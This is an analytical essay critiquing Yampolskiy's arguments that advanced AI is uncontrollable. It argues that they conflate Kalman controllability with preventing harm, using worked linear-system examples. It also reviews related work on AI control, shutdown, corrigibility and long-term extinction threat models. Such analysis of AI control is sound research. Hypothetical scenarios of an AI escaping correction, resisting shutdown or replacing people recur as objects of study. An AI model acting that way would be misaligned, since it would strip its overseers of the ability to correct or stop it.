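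A short search turned up no published criticism of him for confusing the two senses, so the analysis below is a reconstruction, and he might not accept every step as his own. Von Wendt and Ellen's summary in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* drew a complaint that it gave too much space to generic arguments about AI safety, but that complaint was not about the meaning of "control". The passage on controllability takes up less than a page of an 84-page article, so a fault in it would not refute everything else he argues.

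### How the argument runs

Yampolskiy objects that researchers assume the AI control problem has a solution although nobody has proved that one exists. He borrows a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who noticed that people call something impossible either because they have a mathematical proof or because they can't see any way to do it. Yampolskiy aims to show impossibility in the strict sense, with proofs where he can. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later.

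Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. This requires people to be safe, to be in charge, and to gain something from the machine.

He then distinguishes four types of control, using a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control the AI infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control the AI stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

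The types differ in how much the passenger decides and how much the AI decides. The scale therefore measures authority, which is different from both Kalman controllability and prevention. Nothing in the example suggests that the four cars could reach different places, and the most obedient car is the most likely to cause a pile-up. Several epigraphs in the first version of *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) are also about authority. In one, Alan Turing expects the machines "to take control".

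Yampolskiy sets out to prove that people cannot have both safety and control with complete certainty under any of the four types of control. His argument against explicit control is a paradox in which someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" The AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. He compares this with the sentence "This sentence is false" and with Kurt Gödel's proof that consistent systems of arithmetic contain statements they can neither prove nor refute.

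Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by discussing Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He calls humanity as it is H0 and humanity after a long process of improvement H10000000. He argues that H0 would find the values of H10000000 unacceptable, and that an AI serving H10000000 would have to rewire or replace the people alive today. He treats implicit and aligned control as intermediate options that trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

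Yampolskiy sums this up in a graph that shows an AI's autonomy rising and human control over it falling as its capability rises. He allows for an equilibrium at which people give up some capability to keep some control, and grants that such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

The rest of Yampolskiy's case is a survey of impossibility results from about a dozen fields, starting with control theory. He cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, that no election method combines individual rankings into a social ranking satisfactorily. He also cites a machine learning result about classifiers, which are programs that sort people or things into classes. A classifier cannot have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and equally reliable positive verdicts for two groups unless it never errs or the groups have the same base rate. Another example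 is the claim, from astronomy, that nobody could decontaminate a message from aliens with certainty.

### The passage on control theory

Yampolskiy defines controllability as the ability to move a system "around its entire configuration space using a control signal". Configuration space here means the set of all the system's states, so this is the modern version of Kalman's definition. He adds that some states are not controllable, meaning no signal can move the system into them.

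Yampolskiy gets the definition right, but he mistakenly lists "uncontrollability" among the field's well-known impossibility results. Uncontrollability is a property that some linear systems have. Kalman's rank test shows which ones have it, so it can prove that a system is controllable as well as that it isn't.

He also holds that control theory is "directly applicable" to human-level and even superintelligent AI, because engineers can redesign any controlled system to have a separate regulator and a decision-making component. That split might help engineers analyze a machine, but the rank test also requires state variables, an input and an equation that connects them. He gives none of these for an AI in the passage.

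Earlier in the article, he gives a static program that plays noughts and crosses as an example of an AI that is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". But it isn't controllable by the definition he quotes later. Suppose the program moves first and always opens in the centre. No move by its opponent can produce a board on which the program opened in a corner, so part of the configuration space is unreachable. If it also plays perfectly, nobody can bring about a position in which it has lost. People can use the program without worry because they can check its code and know what it will do.

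He could reply that the programmer can rewrite the code and so make the program open wherever she likes. That widens the meaning of "control signal" to include reprogramming. The survey would then have to show that people cannot reprogram an advanced AI into some of its configurations. Whether they can depends on whether they keep access to the code, whether they understand it well enough to change it as intended, and whether the AI resists, and the control-theory results he cites have no bearing on that.

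### A test for equivocation

Philosophers check for equivocation by choosing one meaning for the suspect word and keeping it throughout the argument. "A feather is light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark" fails this test because no single meaning of "light" makes both premises true. The second premise is false if "light" means "not heavy", and the first is false of a crow's feather if it means "pale".

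To apply the test, the control-theory argument has to be written out in full:

1. If solving a problem requires solving a sub-problem that has no solution, the problem has no solution.
2. Control theory has established that some systems are uncontrollable.
3. Control theory applies to advanced AI.
4. Therefore advanced AI is uncontrollable.
5. People can remain safely in control of advanced AI only if it is controllable.
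6. Therefore the AI control problem has no solution.

Yampolskiy states the principle about sub-problems himself, and the claims about control theory follow his text closely. He doesn't state premise 5, but the argument needs it to connect controllability with the question he set out to answer.

Premise 5 is plausible if "controllable" means that people can keep the AI from doing harm and stay in charge of it. In Kalman's sense, premise 5 is false as a general rule, because an operator can keep some uncontrollable systems within safe limits forever. Premise 2 is true in Kalman's sense, and Yampolskiy cites sources for it. It may well be true of some systems in the everyday sense too, but a definition of controllability cannot establish that. The argument therefore needs Kalman's sense up to step 4 and the everyday sense from premise 5 onwards.

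Step 4 has a defect unrelated to ambiguity: it draws a conclusion about a particular case from a result about some cases. Geometry has established that some triangles have no right angle, and geometry applies to roof trusses, but a builder still has to measure a particular truss to find out whether it has one.

How damaging this is depends on what the survey is for, and the article supports more than one answer.

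#### As a proof

Yampolskiy introduces the survey in terms that suggest a proof. He writes that solving the AI control problem will require solving sub-problems "which are known to be unsolvable", and that a solution would mean several established results are wrong.

For controllability, this is mistaken. If engineers found a way to keep a superintelligence safe and obedient forever, Kalman's theorem would still be true, and every published example of an uncontrollable system would still be uncontrollable. To turn the passage into a proof, Yampolskiy would have to show that advanced AI fails the test for controllability and supply the missing premise that the part nobody can influence will cause harm whatever people do with the rest.

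His best reply is that other results in the survey fit the pattern better. By Rice's theorem in computer science, for example, no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioural property, and he takes safety to be such a property. The usual objection is that developers don't have to test arbitrary programs, because they can design one to be safe.

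Yampolskiy accepts this in theory and answers with an estimate. A leading machine-learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people and a safety workshop there perhaps 100, so he infers that about 1 per cent of researchers care about safety. Even if each of them is ten times as productive as the others, they have at most about a 9 per cent chance of building the first human-level AI, which leaves about a 91 per cent chance that nobody will have designed it to be safe. The estimate uses workshop attendance to predict who will build that AI, and attendance is a rough guide at best. Even if the estimate is accurate, it is a forecast about the AI industry and cannot complete a proof that the control problem has no solution.

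#### As evidence by analogy

Elsewhere he makes a weaker claim, that impossibility results from other fields "can be seen as additional evidence" and that, together with expert judgement and past AI failures, they make a strong case. On this reading, the passage on controllability only has to make his conclusion somewhat more probable.

Some linear systems fail Kalman's rank test, which makes them uncontrollable in his sense. This is a fact of algebra, and it holds whether or not the AI control problem is solvable. The existence of such systems is therefore not evidence for either answer, because it is no more likely if the problem is unsolvable than if it is solvable.

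An analogy could still help if uncontrollable systems in engineering were usually dangerous and advanced AI resembled them in relevant ways. Yampolskiy doesn't argue that such systems are usually dangerous, and engineering offers many counterexamples, since designers routinely work with components that they can't influence but know to be stable. He also collects only results about limits. He admits that having to quote briefly forces him to "cherry-pick" and asks readers to consult the originals. Readers who do so for control theory will find theorems about when feedback works as well as when it can't.

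Yampolskiy can also reasonably reply that his case is cumulative. He writes that a single argument would be enough, so if later work disposes of some of his concerns, many others will remain. That is a fair defence of the article as a whole, but it doesn't help the passage on controllability, because an argument that provides no support adds nothing to a cumulative case. The same part of the article also cites W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem, which concern keeping disturbances from spoiling an outcome. Those results are at least about prevention, so their implications for AI need a separate assessment.

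#### As a claim about complete control

Yampolskiy writes in the abstract that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". Perhaps his whole argument is about complete control and nothing weaker, which is the most defensible way to read it.

Late in the article, Yampolskiy says that complete control would require people to be able to set every relevant aspect of the AI's intelligence. They would be able to choose a range of performance, such as an IQ of 70 to 80 or of 160 to 170, remove its ability to drive or to remember faces, and limit how steeply it discounts the future. "Control requires the capability to set any values for the system", he writes, and he includes any moral code and any terminal goals (goals the AI pursues for their own sake).

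This is close to Kalman's idea, as is the definition in Yampolskiy's list about "loading" whatever values people choose. If "control" has this meaning throughout, the charge of equivocation between the survey's definition of controllability and the article's conclusion fails. Yampolskiy would still need to show that advanced AI lacks this property.

The shift comes later, when he moves from "not completely controlled" to "not safe enough". He connects them by arguing that where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". But control can be complete in range, meaning that people can choose any setting, or in reliability, meaning that an unwanted outcome never happens. The possibility of extinction is a reason to want complete reliability, but not complete range, and the quoted definition of controllability is only about range. For example, a parent who locks a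 medicine cabinet wants the lock to hold every time, but she doesn't need to be able to choose her child's tastes.

Yampolskiy requires that people be able to set any values, and a few lines later he writes that "most importantly" they must have "the final say in what the system does or doesn't do". He treats both requirements as parts of "control" in the same paragraph. But someone with the final say can veto an action, and a veto may be enough for prevention without letting her install any values she likes.

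In reply, Yampolskiy could drop the point about range and argue from reliability instead. Even a small risk adds up if people have to run it repeatedly. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year, independent from year to year, amounts to about 63 per cent over a thousand years. This is a serious argument, and saying only that no machine is perfectly safe does not answer it. But it concerns how often safeguards fail and does not depend on Kalman's definition of controllability.

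He could also rely on the burden of proof, which he places on those who claim that the problem can be solved. Taylor & Francis announced the 2024 book under the headline *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled* and reported his conclusion that there is no current evidence that people can control AI safely. This is weaker than the claim in the 2020 and 2022 papers that the control problem is not solvable, since the lack of a proof that something is possible doesn't prove it impossible. But it avoids the equivocation because it uses no result from control theory.

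### Almost every linear system is controllable

Even if prevention required Kalman controllability, the passage would still be misleading about how common uncontrollable systems are. "Some states are not controllable" can mean that some systems have unreachable states or that every system does. Only the first reading is true, and among linear systems, uncontrollable ones are rare in a precise sense.

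Take a plant with two state variables and one input. Let A have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and let B be the column (p, q). Then AB is the column (ap + bq, cp + dq), and the matrix [B AB] has the determinant

cp² + (d − a)pq − bq².

The plant fails the rank test only if this expression is exactly zero. For the cart, it is −1. If someone picks the six numbers at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting zero is nil, just as a perfectly sharp dart has no chance of hitting a line with no width.

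The same holds for any number n of state variables, even with a single input. The determinant of the controllability matrix is a polynomial in the entries of A and B. If it is nonzero, it stays nonzero under small enough changes to those entries, so a controllable plant stays controllable.

If the determinant is zero, an arbitrarily small change can make it non-zero. We can blend the plant with any controllable plant that has the same number of variables, n, such as a chain in which the input feeds one variable and each variable feeds the next. If the controllable plant has weight t and the original has weight 1 − t, the determinant of the blend is a polynomial in t of degree at most n(n + 1)/2. It isn't zero at t = 1, so it has at most n(n + 1)/2 roots, and some values of t arbitrarily close to zero avoid them all. Mathematicians summarize these two facts by calling the set of controllable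 pairs open and dense. The same holds with more inputs, because they only add columns to the matrix.

So a single input can in theory steer a thousand variables in almost every linear plant. This doesn't show that advanced AI is controllable, because an AI isn't a linear plant with random entries, and a plant that barely passes the test may need enormous inputs. Real machines also commonly have entries that are exactly zero, because designers leave many parts unconnected. If the six numbers above can only be −1, 0 or 1, then 265 of the 729 possible plants (about 36 per cent) fail the test.

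Yampolskiy wrote only that perfect control "could be unattainable" even for relatively simple systems, and one uncontrollable system is enough to make this true. But a reader who learns from the survey that uncontrollability is a well-known impossibility result will probably take it for a law that applies to every system, like the law that rules out perpetual motion. Among linear systems, uncontrollability is the exception, and people would have to study a particular AI to find out whether it is an exception of the same kind.

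### What "Disobey!" refutes

The paradox of the order "Disobey!" has a different fault. It shows only that nothing can obey every order a person can utter, but Yampolskiy uses it to argue that safe explicit control is impossible.

The order requires an action that doesn't count as obeying it. Any action would then count as obedience exactly when it doesn't, which is a contradiction. The contradiction comes from the order itself, so no listener can obey it, however willing, intelligent or powerful.

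The paradox also doesn't show that an AI can't be prevented from doing harm. A self-driving car whose passenger shouts "Disobey!" can carry on to the agreed destination at a sensible speed. By Yampolskiy's reasoning the car is now uncontrolled, but it has hit nobody. The paradox doesn't refute Kalman controllability either, because "Disobey!" doesn't name a state. A machine could be steerable into all of its states and still be unable to satisfy this order.

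In a footnote, Yampolskiy offers "disobey my orders" as a longer version of the order. If this covers only later orders, the paradox disappears, because the AI can comply by ignoring every order after it. This case is more worrying in practice, since a single consistent order would end the owner's authority. A designer can guard against this by making the AI refuse that order, which protects the owner better even though the AI then obeys fewer orders.

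Yampolskiy's conclusion about explicit control doesn't depend on a paradox. If someone orders an AI to do harm that it is capable of doing, it must either do the harm or disobey. He makes this point when he warns that people in control may give "explicitly malevolent orders". The argument is sound, and it shows that total obedience is incompatible with preventing harm as long as anyone might give a harmful order.

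But people who care about prevention can give up total obedience and ask for an AI that carries out every order except those that would lead to an unwanted state. Such an AI lies between explicit and delegated control, a range for which the article gives no separate proof. Yampolskiy calls implicit and aligned control "just intermediates" between the two extremes and infers that they guarantee neither safety nor control. That doesn't follow, because an intermediate can succeed even if both extremes fail.

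Yampolskiy's best answer is to ask who decides which states are unwanted. If people can change the list, a malicious person may change it too, but if nobody can, everyone has lost the power to correct a mistake. In his version of the dilemma, either the AI is safe from malicious users' control, in which case "the rest of us also lose control", or it is not safe. This is a real difficulty that more careful wording cannot remove. Countries face a version of it when they decide how hard their constitutions should be to amend. Most make amendment difficult but possible, which reduces both dangers without eliminating either. He would say that this isn't good enough when the stakes are extinction, but that objection is again about reliability.

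The graph of capability, autonomy and control has the same weakness as the treatment of the four types. If autonomy means that the AI decides for itself, then human control in the sense of authority falls as autonomy rises, more or less by definition. Safety need not fall with it, though Yampolskiy calls increased autonomy "synonymous with decreased safety". A car's airbag fires without the driver's approval, and she would be less safe if it needed her approval first. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the argument, Yampolskiy concedes part of this, writing that as AI becomes more capable "its capacity to make us safe increases" along with its autonomy. Which effect is larger depends on the system, and he offers no data or equation for working out where the curves lie.

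An airbag has one narrow function, whereas Yampolskiy is writing about superintelligence. For that case he adds the premise that people are neither in control nor safe as long as the AI's values differ from theirs. That may well be true if the difference is large and the AI is powerful enough to act on it. But the premise is about the AI's values and abilities. He supports it by discussing how a superintelligent adviser's values would differ from those of the people it advises, and nothing in that discussion depends on whether anyone can move the AI around its entire configuration space.

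## Do other writers who join control theory to AI risk make the same move?

Most do not. Several writers have connected control theory to AI risk since 2017, and none of those discussed below concludes that AI is unsafe because some systems fail Kalman's test. Some explicitly define "control" in their own way. The strongest conclusion, that no general AI can stay safe in the long run, rests on a claim about detecting and correcting errors, so checking whether terms change meaning cannot settle whether it is true.

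### Chong on controlling controllers

The control engineer Edwin Chong comes closest to making the same move as Yampolskiy. As president of the IEEE Control Systems Society, he wrote a column called "The Control Problem" for the April 2017 issue of IEEE Control Systems Magazine, which also carried a tribute to Kalman. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chong traces the risk from AI to a lack of controllability and then to an instability of controllers. He calls the problem "one of controlling controllers" and says that, in principle, it is not all that different from the problems in control textbooks.

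A small example shows that his two diagnoses call for different remedies. Suppose a plant follows x(k+1) = 2x(k) + v(k), where a machine sets v and people can only send the machine a number r. If the machine uses the rule v = −0.5x + r, the state follows x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + r(k). People can then bring the state to any value in one step, but it grows by half at each step when r is zero. If the machine instead uses v = −1.5x, the state halves at every step and people have no influence over it. An engineer worried about controllability would therefore replace the second rule, while one worried about stability would replace the first.

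Chong does not commit the fallacy, because his conclusions do not depend on which diagnosis is right. He infers only that the problem belongs to his field, and he thinks it at least plausible that control engineers can make important contributions. He leaves open whether anyone will find a remedy. His successors have returned to the subject. The archive in the IEEE Control Systems Society's *President's Message* (2026) includes a 2024 column by Magnus Egerstedt called "Chatbots as Tools or Existential Threats".

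### A survey that keeps control and safety apart

Yampolskiy co-wrote a more careful set of definitions than the one in his own papers. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty results that might limit what AI can do or what people can do with it. They write that system A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve the set of states that A desires. They define safety separately, as never leaving the desired set, and robustness as staying in it despite perturbations. They also model safety as a game against an ideal adversary. Together, these conditions come very close to prevention, and none of them requires A to be able to reach every state.

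They warn that control in this sense is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves. A driver in full control of a car can still drive it into a wall. Arguments from uncontrollability instead infer a lack of safety from a lack of control, which the definitions don't support either. A component that decays by itself can stay in the desired set forever without any influence from A.

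Commenting on the definition, they write that by "control" they usually mean output controllability, which requires that some input can bring the output to any value. The definition itself requires much less. Someone who can pump water into a tank but cannot drain it can always raise the level above the line she wants. By the definition she controls the tank, although she cannot lower the level from 50 centimetres to 20.

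Brcic and Yampolskiy call an outcome catastrophic if no return to the desired set is possible. This definition applies to some disasters only after they have become unavoidable. For example, the doubling plant with the weak motor eventually leaves its allowed range from any start beyond 0.5, whatever the operator does, but by their definition there is no catastrophe until it leaves. To prevent a catastrophe, people also have to know which states inside the desired set lead out of it.

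Their table of results has separate entries for "Uncontrollability of dynamical systems" and "Uncontrollability of AI". They mark the first as proven, which repeats the mistake of listing a property of some systems as if it were an impossibility theorem. For the second, they cite Yampolskiy's own paper and mark its proof as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". These conditions are probably orders like "Disobey!", since they class the result as deductive and many of the proofs in that class rely on self-reference. Yampolskiy co-wrote the table, but in his own papers he makes the far stronger claim that the control problem is not solvable. Their general conclusion, that deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, is also modest.

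### Their mistake about observability

Brcic and Yampolskiy do make an error in control theory in the 2021 preprint when they write that state controllability "is impossible without observability". A system is observable if someone who knows its inputs and outputs can work out its inner state. If they were right, one could argue that AI is uncontrollable simply because people can rarely tell from an AI's answers what is going on inside it.

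They derive the claim from a real theorem, duality, but duality links two different systems. Transposing the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B], so that its columns become rows, leaves its rank unchanged. The transposed matrix is used to test the observability of a second plant, which has the transpose of A in place of A and the transpose of B as its sensor matrix. A plant is therefore controllable exactly when this second plant is observable. Whether the original plant is observable depends on C, the matrix that determines what its sensors show. C does not appear in the test for controllability, so a controllable plant would still pass that test with every sensor unplugged.

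A plant with one working sensor is enough for a counterexample:

x1(k+1) = x1(k) + u(k)
x2(k+1) = 2x2(k) + u(k)
y(k) = x1(k)

Here A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), B is the column (1, 1), and C is the row (1, 0). AB is (1, 2), so the matrix [B AB] has determinant 1 and rank 2, and the plant is controllable. For example, an input of 5 followed by −5 takes it from (0, 0) to (0, 5). But CA equals C, so the observability matrix has rank 1 and the plant is not observable. The sensor measures only x1, and x2 never affects the output.

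She cannot keep such a plant safe by watching its output. Suppose x2 has to stay within 1 of zero and she doesn't know whether the plant started at (0, 0) or at (0, 0.1). Given the same inputs, both starts produce the same output, so a policy that relies on the output will choose the same inputs for both. The gap between the two possible values of x2 then doubles at each step, from 0.1 to 3.2 after five steps. The two values can't both be within 1 of zero at that point, so her policy fails for at least one of the starts.

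If x2 halved at each step instead of doubling, her ignorance of its starting value would matter less with each step. So people who rely on feedback need to be able to detect a component that can grow and do harm. Brcic and Yampolskiy attached this condition for prevention to Kalman's sense of control, where it does not belong. The confusion may also explain why they group unobservability and uncontrollability under "indistinguishability", their heading for limits that come from lost information. An unobservable plant does lose information, because different states look alike from outside, but a plant is uncontrollable because no input leads to some of its states.

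### Perrier's case for using control theory

Perrier's *Out of Control* (2025) treats control theory as a neglected set of tools, whereas Yampolskiy treats it as a source of limits. Perrier argues that findings in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, often concern particular models and do not generalise. Perrier also argues that the field has no shared map of where in a system each safeguard acts or how the safeguards affect one another. The paper proposes using formal control theory to make the research more rigorous and mapping the safeguards onto a stack of ten layers, from the physical hardware through training and behaviour to governance.

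One part of this proposal comes close to confusing the two senses of control. Under the heading "Control is Ubiquitous", Perrier lists thermal management, sandboxing, filters against harmful outputs and impact assessments as forms of control. They are all control in some everyday sense, but that does not show that the theorems of control theory apply to them; an impact assessment, for example, has no matrix A. Perrier partly guards against this inference by adding that the upper layers also need theories of economic incentives and social choice.

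To show how the method would work, Perrier offers a toy model. The state w is the list of a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the input u is the update that the training algorithm applies:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)
y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

Here ξ is the noise in training, y is a safety score such as a measure of toxicity, c is a known list of coefficients, and v is the noise in the score. The aim is to keep y close to a target. In Kalman's terms, A is the identity matrix and B is its negative. The plant is controllable in a single step only because every weight is assumed to have its own input.

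Perrier wants to estimate the weights from the score with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring a hidden state from noisy measurements. But the score is a single number, and because A is the identity, every row of the observability matrix is c. With two or more weights, the model is therefore unobservable even though it is controllable, which makes it another counterexample to Brcic and Yampolskiy's claim.

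This is also a problem for Perrier's solution, which relies on the filter settling into a steady state. The equation for that state has a solution only if the training noise acts along a single direction in the space of weights. Otherwise the filter's uncertainty about combinations of weights that don't affect the score grows without limit. Suppose there are two weights, the score depends only on the first, and noise shifts the second by a typical 0.1 at each step. After 10,000 steps the second weight has typically drifted by about 10, while the score has stayed near its target. Developers can avoid this problem by reading their model's weights directly, but they would still have to know how those weights determine its behaviour, which the toy model takes as given.

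Even if the filter worked, the controller would not achieve prevention, because it minimises an average cost. Perrier accepts this and argues that high-probability bounds may be more practical than absolute guarantees. Such bounds give less protection the more often the system runs, because small risks add up over many steps.

The main objection Perrier considers is that language models have billions of parameters and behave in ways that no tractable equation describes. Perrier replies that robust and stochastic control exist to handle uncertainty, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. That is true of the theory, but its guarantees cover only the uncertainty that somebody has described in advance, and the toy model doesn't describe the uncertainty in a real AI. Critics also point out that an AI may learn to satisfy a formal target without doing what people wanted. Perrier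 answers that every method based on optimisation has this problem, and that some control techniques are designed for opponents who exploit errors in the model, but those techniques don't fix a safety score that misses some harms.

Perrier does not equivocate, but uses engineering terms in their engineering sense and concludes by recommending research, not by claiming what is possible. The value of that research depends on whether anyone can model an actual AI well enough for the tools to outperform existing methods.

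### Controllability as a gate

Li and Lu (2026) redefine controllability in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*. They describe a deployed AI by two variables, its capability S and a permission variable c, which is the probability that a supervising gate takes effect when people need it. They call the system controllable if the gate holds. They state that they mean permission, "allow/deny", and that pushing a system into a certain state is a different problem. This is not equivocation, because they state the new meaning openly. However, they explain it late in the paper, and in the abstract they promise "steerability", which a gate that can only allow or deny does not provide.

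Their central idea is that supervisors have to be able to tell apart as many kinds of behaviour as the AI displays. They measure this demand as log2(1 + MS) bits, where M is the size of the range of tasks and S runs from 0 to 1. If M is 1,023 and S is 1, meaning the AI can do every task, the demand is 10 bits. Supervision also decays as staff leave, standards drift and developers update the model. If a tenth of the supervisors' discriminating power decays each month, people have to restore at least 1 bit a month to keep up, so the gate holds if they restore 1.25 bits and fails if they restore 0.8. Once supervision falls too far behind, it starts to break down, and rebuilding it is much harder than maintaining it. Mathematicians call this kind of point a bifurcation, where a stable state appears or vanishes as conditions change.

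Li and Lu conclude that greater capability does not bring greater controllability. They come close to assuming this, because in their model capability increases the demand on the gate while the productivity of supervisors stays constant. They concede that if AI auditors became more productive as capability grew, supervision might keep pace indefinitely. They also claim that their criteria for capability and controllability share no quantity, although S appears in the demand on the gate.

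Li and Lu's evidence is about people who check other people's work. In two randomised trials, reviewers caught between 21 and 30 per cent of errors in one pass. Li and Lu calculate from this that it would take 8 to 13 independent reviews to miss no more than 5 per cent. Four large open-source software projects averaged about 1.3 reviewers per change. Li and Lu acknowledge that nobody has verified any of their claims on a real system. They also report that measured audit costs rise faster with scope than their logarithmic formula predicts, so the formula will underestimate the cost of supervising an AI with a very wide range of tasks.

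A gate can work well for prevention, but only where refusal is safe. If a bank's computer refuses a transfer, the money stays where it was. If a gate cuts off an autopilot mid-flight, the aircraft may crash because nobody is flying it. In the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), refusing every input lets the state grow without bound from any start except zero. People who want to rely on a gate therefore need to know what the system will do after an action is blocked, which they can't learn by measuring how reliably the gate closes.

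Li and Lu give better support for their claim that the gate must be independent of the machine it supervises. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose interlock failed after its designers moved it into the machine's own software.

### Ellen and Landry on limits that last forever

Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, describes a research programme aiming to show that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot stay safe in the long term. The technical argument comes from the systems theorist Forrest Landry. Ellen takes the definition of control from Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey and adds that, in practice, controlling an AGI means tracking and correcting its effects. "Long term" means forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. Safety means only that conditions on Earth stay within the range humans need to survive.

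These definitions concern prevention and do not use Kalman's sense. In the forum post *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable?*, Ellen also warns against accidentally switching between meanings during an argument. For example, an AI that optimises its outputs towards not killing people is different from an AI that does not cause everyone's death.

The argument assumes that every method of control is a feedback loop, which has to sense what is happening, model it, simulate its effects, compare them with some standard and correct them. Each step has limits. Sensors miss small changes, chaotic processes can amplify what they miss, and corrections arrive late. Some effects of an AGI will therefore escape correction. Any machine parts whose side effects help them persist and multiply will become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Machines tolerate a much wider range of temperatures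 and pressures than people do, so over time these effects will push the environment out of the range that humans can survive. Ellen calls this "substrate-needs convergence".

The weak step in the argument is the one from incomplete correction to eventual disaster. Ellen rightly asks whether the degree of control that is possible is greater than the degree that is necessary, but showing that sensing and correction are limited does not settle this. Suppose that each year the existing harmful change to the environment grows by 5 per cent through selection, corrections remove 10 per cent of it, and machines then add one new unit. Each year's total is 0.945 times the previous one plus 1, and it levels off at about 18 units. If people can live with 20, they are safe indefinitely, even though 90 per cent of the damage goes uncorrected every year. If selection adds 15 per cent instead of 5, the multiplier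 is 1.035 and the damage grows without limit.

The argument is stronger for harm that nobody detects. Corrections do not reduce such harm, so even without selection it grows by a unit a year and passes 20 in the twenty-first year. This is the same problem as the invisible x2. To make their case, Landry and Ellen would have to show either that an AGI must have at least one effect that stays undetected, keeps growing and is lethal, or that selection must outpace correction. The post omits the formal reasoning for brevity, and general limits on measurement do not establish either claim.

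Readers have objected on several grounds. One commenter agrees that containing an AI as it becomes more intelligent is probably fraught, but rejects the conclusion because an aligned AI, one that wants people to be safe, might not need containing. Another thinks control may not have to work on arbitrarily powerful systems, as long as it keeps AI safe for long enough to get important work out of it.

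In response to the suggestion about buying time, Ellen said that "control" here includes the AI's capacity to control the effects of its own components. On that reading the argument also applies to well-meaning machines, but the AI is then doing the controlling instead of people. An AGI might be able to correct its effects even if people cannot, so the claim about the AGI needs separate support. Ellen also does not show that disaster would come before the important work is done.

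A third commenter suggested that superhuman robustness might make failures so rare that nobody would expect one even on geological timescales. Ellen defines the long term as having no end, so a constant annual risk, however small, would eventually add up to near certainty. But if the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over all time stays below 2 per cent. Anyone arguing for convergence on extinction therefore needs to explain why the risk cannot keep falling fast enough to prevent it.

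The same commenter pointed to India, where most Hindus have never accepted eating cows, as an example of a more intelligent species restraining itself for many generations. Ellen rejected arguments from human restraint as equivocation because humans are not AGI. That difference is a fair reason to doubt the analogy, but the argument does not equivocate, because "restraint" means the same thing in both cases. The commenter concluded that the considerations show at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not in logic. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be true, but it does not defend the impossibility theorem that the research programme set out to find.

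## Does any part of controlling an AI need controllability?

One defence of joining the two senses is that controlling an AI involves more than preventing harm. An AI locked in a room where it never hurts anyone is safe, but its owners may also want to stop it, correct its mistakes, or give it work that nobody has thought of yet. Each of these requires moving the AI from its current state to another, which is the subject of Kalman's definition. On this defence, control includes steering, so an argument from a lack of controllability to a lack of control doesn't confuse two meanings of a word.

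Researchers now make these demands using the engineers' own word, "controllability". Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define it as an AI system's ability to remain "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" by explicit signals while it runs, and to stay useful when nobody sends any. They don't equivocate, because they define the term explicitly. Constraining a system is prevention, but interrupting, overriding and redirecting it require that people can bring it into some other state. How much of Kalman controllability these three abilities require depends on which states people need to reach.

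### Five demands and what each requires

| What people want | Weakest property that serves it | What the property requires |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never does harm | Prevention | Some policy keeps it out of the unwanted states, whatever the disturbances |
| They can shut it down | Controllability to the origin | From every state, some input leads to one rest state |
| They can correct it | Reaching an acceptable set | From every state that may occur, some input leads to an acceptable state |
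| It obeys any order about its results | Output controllability | For every state and every output, some input leads from the one to the other |
| They can steer it to anything at all | Kalman controllability | For every starting state and every target state, some input leads from the first to the second |

Kalman controllability guarantees the three properties directly above it in the table, provided that at least one state is acceptable and people only order outputs that some state produces. It doesn't guarantee prevention, as the examples of the cart and the plant with disturbances showed. Prevention is also the only property in the table that doesn't require the machine to reach a target.

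*Shutdown.* Take a machine with two state variables. The first is a scratch memory that the machine wipes at every step, and the second is a setting that stays as it is until somebody changes it:

x1(k+1) = 0
x2(k+1) = x2(k) + u(k)

A has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), B is the column (0, 1), and AB is the same column, so the rank is 1 and the machine fails the test. No input affects x1, so nobody can bring the machine to (1, 0). But the policy u = −x2 brings every state to rest in one step, so people can always stop the machine even though they can't steer it to every state. From (7, 3), for example, an input of −3 leads to (0, 0), where the machine stays.

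A defender can object that this example is special because its A has no inverse. When A has an inverse, as it usually does in engineering, the two kinds of controllability coincide, and a failed rank test proves that some states can't be brought exactly to zero. But shutting down a machine rarely requires reaching exactly zero. A component that nobody can influence and that halves at each step falls from 1 to below 0.001 in ten steps. For shutdown in this looser sense, the plant only has to be stabilisable. Unplugging a machine also changes how it behaves from then on, which a linear plant with a fixed A can't represent.

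Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, models shutdown as a state in which the AI stays off whatever anyone does, while the world around it keeps changing. Since no input leads from "off" back to "on", a system with a permanent off switch can't be Kalman controllable, and its owners have good reason to want it that way.

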